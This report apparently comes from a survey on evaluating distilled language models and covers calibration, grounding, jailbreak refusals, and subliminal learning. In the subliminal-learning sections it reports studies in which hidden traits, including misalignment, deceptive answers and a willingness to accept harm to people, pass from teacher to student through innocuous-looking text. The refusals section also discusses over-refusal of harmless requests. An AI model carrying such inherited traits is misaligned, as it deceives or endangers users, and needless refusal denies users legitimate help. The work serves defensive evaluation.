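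Developers distil models to make them smaller, cheaper or more specialised, so they expect to lose some abilities. Wang doesn't ask for a perfect copy. A student that only summarises news articles doesn't need its teacher's ability to write code. But users can still be surprised if nobody tells them which ability is missing. For a narrow task with little at stake, Wang accepts that the main score and a very short statement may be enough.

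Some capabilities take more work to measure than others. MetaCompress adds almost no work, because it reuses outputs the developer already has from testing both models. Attacks that query a model many times for each input take more, as do tests of agents that run for hours. Wang proposes measuring only the losses that matter for the intended use and listing the others as unmeasured.

That answer leaves developers to choose the capabilities, the inputs and the measure. Wang also sets no thresholds, since a loss that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another. A developer who wants a flattering statement can pick capabilities that the student is known to have kept. Choosing the capabilities before training starts, as with a held-out test, would make this harder.

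Outsiders can use a closed teacher only by sending prompts and reading the replies, so they can't examine it fully. Without the teacher's probabilities, the developer can't calculate the KL divergence. Wang responds that repeated samples, tool use and cited sources still reveal a good deal. Repeated samples do work for common behaviour. If a teacher gives a certain answer half the time, 100 samples will usually estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. But a fault that appears in one reply in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. The entry for unmeasured losses will therefore be long for a closed teacher, and may include some of the most serious faults.

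The hardest objection to the formula is that a student may differ from its teacher because it is better. Stanton and colleagues' student models outperformed their teachers by not copying them exactly, and Li and colleagues' mathematics student would have been better at code if it had copied its teacher less. Wang therefore asks developers to sort differences into harmful losses, acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and differences they haven't measured. As with teacher hacking, this sorting requires correct answers, or at least a clear description of how the product should behave. Where neither exists, as with the tone of a conversation, the developer can report that the student has changed but not whether it has got worse.

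## Confidence, refusals and inherited traits

A student model that scores well on benchmarks may still state wrong answers confidently, invent details, answer requests it should refuse, or inherit unintended traits from its teacher. Capability benchmarks seldom reveal these problems because they mostly count correct answers.

### Confidence

In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A program can then accept the confident answers and send the rest to a larger model or a person.

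Evaluators measure confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability the model gives its top option. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number after its answer, or sample several responses and take the share that give the most common answer. If six of eight responses give that answer, the confidence is 0.75.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, sort answers by confidence into ten equal bins from 0 to 1 and calculate

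$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share that are correct. Suppose a student answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are correct (75%), and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 26 are correct (65%). The ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$. Its average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.71, so its overall overconfidence is only 0.07. The ECE is higher because the student is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and these errors don't cancel.

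A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A student that is right 70% of the time and always states 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Small tests also inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated student states 0.7 for every question in a bin, its measured accuracy will differ from 0.7 by 0.21 on average when the bin has three questions, and by 0.04 when it has 100.

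*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence before and after self-distillation with the method that Shenfeld and colleagues used to teach recent facts. The last column of the table shows the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer had higher confidence, with ties counted as failures. "Corrected" refers to the version of the method developed in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

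| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, before | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 31% |
| After self-distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 | 39% |
| After corrected version | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 | 60% |
| Tool use, before | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 | 40% |
| After self-distillation | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 | 9% |
| After corrected version | 70.6% | 0.699 | 0.228 | 56% |

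Average confidence rose after self-distillation in all eight of Zhang, Peng and colleagues' comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods. Accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearest harm is in tool use, where Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was almost total for nearly every answer and stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's confidence got better at separating them on the same task.

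According to the researchers, a teacher with the answer in its prompt has good reason to be certain, and the student learns to express the same certainty without having the answer. Their corrected version samples the student several times on each training prompt and replaces the stated confidence with the share of correct attempts. If five of eight attempts succeed, the student learns to state 0.625. Eight attempts per prompt were enough. On the science questions, the correction went too far: the student's average confidence was 0.38, but half its answers were right.

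Teachers that don't see the answer can also pass on overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student, trained on the probabilities of a small, well-calibrated network that predicted answers from the teacher's internal activations, was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. Both students had the same teacher model, so the difference came from which probabilities they imitated.

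Teacher size also affects students' confidence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares students' confidence with their teachers' predictions. Students trained only on their teacher's top token were overconfident when the teacher was small. With larger teachers, they became underconfident on the tokens where their confidence was low.

The on-policy loss is slow to correct a confident student. When the student writes a token to which it gave probability $p$ and the teacher gives probability $q$, the standard method applies a training signal of $(\log q-\log p)(1-p)$ to the token's score. If $p=0.99$ and $q=0.5$, the signal is only −0.007, although the teacher is far less certain. Cao and colleagues found that a student gave a probability above 0.9 to about 72% of the tokens it wrote, but these tokens supplied only 2.4% of the total training signal.

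They replaced the force with $q-p$, which is −0.49 in this example. Over three training runs with each method, students trained with the new force averaged 51.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, and those trained with the standard method averaged 44.4. The new students also gave fewer tokens a very high probability and had a lower ECE on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With three other teacher-student pairs, the gain in accuracy was only 1 to 2 points.

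### Confident errors on questions the student used to answer

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, examined questions that students had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but failed afterwards. The researchers had deliberately made the teachers bad to learn from, so the number of failures is weak evidence about ordinary distillation, but the kinds of failure are still worth looking for.

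On factual questions, the students often wrote fluent, confident answers that were false or nonsensical. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing, and that the students learned to guess without having the teacher's knowledge. They describe a large gap between p@16 and majority-vote accuracy as a sign of this failure. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, however, the gap was larger for the original Gemma student (37 points) than for the damaged one (26 points).

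On reasoning problems, some students reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify" and changed to a wrong one. Teachers given the same partial responses kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time. Other students repeated short phrases until the response ended, or drifted into a different answer format. These faults all look the same in an accuracy score, so a developer has to read some of the failed responses to know which one to fix.

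Ordinary teachers can also reward errors. Zhan and colleagues compared correct and wrong responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student wrote to the same question. An unaltered 8-billion-parameter teacher gave the wrong response the lower loss on 36% of one set of mathematics problems and on 60% of the questions in SuperGPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the figures were 35% and 66%. The loss adds up over the whole response, so some wrong responses may have had the lower loss only because they were shorter.

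### Grounding

A response is grounded if the source supports its claims, which is different from being factually accurate. A summary that repeats the article's mistake is still grounded, but adding a true fact that isn't in the article makes the summary ungrounded.

Chaganti trained copies of the same 0.6-billion-parameter student model to summarise and label news articles, using three teachers. One was a reasoning model and another was an ordinary instruction-following model, both with 8 billion parameters. The third was a commercial service that used a 120-billion-parameter teacher and generated extra training data. Three judge models compared each summary with the full article and decided by majority vote whether it was faithful.

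| Student's teacher | Summary quality | Label accuracy | Faithful, all 93 articles | Faithful, 22 short articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 56.3 | 47.9% | 70% | 64% |
| 8B reasoning model | 75.1 | 55.3% | 73% | 55% |
| 8B instruction model | 56.9 | 57.8% | 78% | 74% |
| 120B commercial service | 71.0 | 66.3% | 66% | 36% |

The students of the two 8-billion-parameter teachers differed greatly in summary quality, and the difference held in all three pairs of training runs. Much of it came from the better student's more specific takeaways. The commercial service's student was best at labels but worst at faithfulness. A developer who chose a teacher by summary quality would pick the reasoning model, but its student became less faithful on short articles than before training.

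That last result is uncertain because it comes from only 22 articles. With one summary per article, the difference between 55% and 74% would be only 1.3 standard errors. The difference between the same two groups of students isn't significant over all 93 articles either ($p=0.19$). The failures are plausible, since a student with little text to summarise has to stay vague or invent something. In one example, the reasoning model's student described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", though the article did not.

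Testing the teachers would not have revealed the problem, because both 8-billion-parameter teachers were faithful on 96% of the articles. Prompting the starting student with two or three worked examples, without any training, gave 83% faithfulness and a summary quality of 70.2. This kind of prompting is a serious alternative to distillation for products where invented claims are unacceptable.

The judges need checks as well. Chaganti gave them 30 summaries paired with the wrong articles, and they rated none as faithful. This shows that they can detect gross mismatches, but not that they can detect one invented detail in an otherwise good summary. When they were given only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they marked down claims that came from later in the text, which made the student appear less faithful than it was.

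### Refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. Models are often easier to jailbreak in languages for which they had little safety training. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by distilling a safer model. They trained three students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or invalid.

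| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe responses to only 3.1% of the prompts, but every student's rate of unsafe responses rose after distillation. In repeat runs, the increase was statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Llama still gave fewer safe responses, because more of its responses were irrelevant or unreadable. All three students also got worse at school-level mathematics, by 5 to 8 points. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also gave more unsafe responses after distillation.

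Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect the teacher's more nuanced responses caused much of the harm. About a third of its responses discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of just declining. A large model may be able to do this safely, but a small one learns to engage with such prompts. All three students had a lower unsafe rate when trained only on simple refusals than when trained on all the responses, and for two of them the rate fell below its starting level. The smaller training set may account for some of this improvement.

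It is also unclear whether the students trained on simple refusals became better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more often. The jailbreak test measures only wrongful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Wrongful refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, was not measured.

Suppose distillation cuts a student's wrongful compliance from 10% to 2% but raises its wrongful refusal from 5% to 40%. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, the student carries out 2 harmful requests instead of 10, but refuses 3,960 harmless ones instead of 495. A test of only harmful requests would miss the added refusals. A student that has stopped refusing anything would likewise look more helpful on a test of only harmless requests.

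The harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones, because almost any model will answer a request for a recipe. One example is a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest, which Cheng and colleagues used to check their method for choosing training mixes, contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. Evaluators should also count invalid responses separately. In languages missing from its training data, Qwen3-8B wrote fewer invalid responses after distillation but more unsafe ones, so it had been safer before partly because it couldn't answer.

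### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers can filter harmful answers out of the teacher's text, but a trait can pass to the student through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues, whose experiments appeared in *Nature* in 2026, named this subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, follow the same steps:

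1. They instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard every response that contains anything else.
3. They train the original model, without the instruction, on 30,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the trained student about its favourite animal.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both teacher and student, the students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Students can also inherit harmful traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that Cloud and colleagues' students became misaligned, giving harmful or deceptive answers, after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

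Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, and a simplified version of their theory shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters are $\theta+\Delta$, where $\theta$ is the student's current position and $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

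$$\Delta\cdot J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves the distance unchanged to first order. If the two models have different starting parameters, $\Delta$ doesn't describe the difference between them, and the argument fails.

The argument explains why a shared base model helps, but it doesn't show that one is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is, using small models that share only parts of their history. They compared students of teachers with an animal preference to control students, which learned from number lists generated without that preference. The table shows how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded every control's, and the median increase among those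 students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain, but it was usually much weaker when the models differed. Some of the strongest cases came after long training that had made the student worse at ordinary language.

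On-policy distillation weakens the protection against inherited traits that comes from using different base models for the teacher and student. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The full probabilities include animal names, so the student could learn the preference quite directly even though its text never mentioned bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

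Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher score only the tokens the student wrote in response to harmless prompts, as in the common form of on-policy distillation. Misalignment still transferred, about as strongly as when the student saw the teacher's full probabilities and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's text. The teacher and student came from the same model, as do many specialist teachers and the students that labs now merge them into. A harmful trait that one specialist picks up could therefore reach the merged model even if the training text looks clean.

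### Whether real teachers pass on their traits

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested a trait that the teacher's developers had not implanted for an experiment. Chinese models often refuse or soften answers on subjects that are politically sensitive there. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, then checked whether the student had become censored. They work for CTGT, a company that sells models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They released their prompts, evaluation code and models.

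The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair covers the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from different companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the scores within each pair separates censorship of Chinese subjects from general caution about difficult subjects.

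On the 76 pairs about core political subjects, the teacher scored 45.45 points higher on the Chinese question. The student's difference was 0.43 points before distillation and −1.39 after, which isn't a significant change. On all 152 pairs, the teacher's difference was 32.02, while the differences for the original student and both trained versions were between 2.58 and 3.94. One trained version had learned from its own corrected reasoning instead of DeepSeek's, and it did just as well at finance. This is good evidence that the censorship didn't transfer in this case. The teacher and student came from different families, and the only teacher text the student saw was about financial problems, so the result doesn't cover on-policy distillation or training on general conversation.

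Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a trait can pass between model families through ordinary correct answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when it helped reach a goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained students from three other model families on these answers and tested the students on ManagerBench, where a model has to choose between its goal and people's safety.

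A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The figures for a Granite student were 52% and 28%. On-policy distillation produced smaller but significant differences of 7 and 9 points. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and the Granite student hardly showed it.

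The signal was nearly impossible to see in the text. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions, often at words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the difference between the students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it.

The results may differ because the traits are of different kinds. A general willingness to trade safety for a goal might subtly affect how a model reasons about anything, while censorship depends on subjects that never come up in financial problems. Tang and Yen also compared students of two teachers they had altered in opposite directions, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Their work shows that transfer between model families is possible, but not how common it is when teachers haven't been altered this way.

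Ordinary refusal tests would have missed the trait, because the students' results on two benchmarks of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern by teacher. ManagerBench also tests for excessive caution, using scenarios where the only risk is to property and the model should go ahead. Compared with the untrained students, students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teacher protected people more often but went ahead less often in the property scenarios. Without the property scenarios, the change would have looked like a pure gain in safety.

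The choice of questions can hide a trait in other ways. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that a student may show an inherited trait only if the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation, matches the one used in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's preference for one colour can also raise the student's preference for related colours. A test that asks only about the teacher's favourite colour would miss the change in related colours.

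### What to test at every checkpoint

Confidence takes the least extra work to measure, because the monitoring suite already includes several attempts at each problem. Cao and colleagues tested their student every 20 updates with eight attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The agreement among those attempts gives a confidence figure for each problem, so the student doesn't need to generate any new text. Thirty problems are too few for a reliable ECE, but enough to plot average confidence against accuracy at each checkpoint. Evaluators can calculate ECE at just a few checkpoints, using a test of several hundred questions.

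The same attempts show which problems the starting student solved by majority vote but the checkpoint fails. Running the starting student twice shows how many results would change by chance.

Refusal tests also take so little compute that they can be run every time. A set of 100 harmful and 100 similar but harmless prompts needs only 200 responses, most of them far shorter than a solution to a competition problem. This set would have detected Gemma's rise from 5.0% to 21.6%, which is 3.6 standard errors with 100 prompts. It would have missed Qwen's rise from 5.7% to 8.3%, so the final checkpoint still needs a test with thousands of prompts.

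Checking grounding takes more work because a judge has to read every source in full. Chaganti's student takes about 0.8 seconds per article, so it can write 100 summaries in under a minute and a half, but three judges then have to make 300 assessments. A reasonable compromise is to use one judge every few checkpoints and the full panel at the end. The set should include at least 100 short sources. With 100, the difference between 55% and 74% would be 2.9 standard errors.

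Inherited traits are quicker to test for when the developer knows what to look for. Tang, Anand and Paulo measured a preference as the probability of one next token, which takes almost no computing time. Scoring 304 written answers with four judges, as Yu and colleagues did, takes 1,216 assessments per checkpoint. A more practical approach is to run the long tests on the teacher and the starting student before training, and then track the traits where they differ with a few questions. The developer should repeat the long tests on the final student, because Tang, Anand and Paulo found that teachers with equally strong preferences can pass them on to very different degrees.
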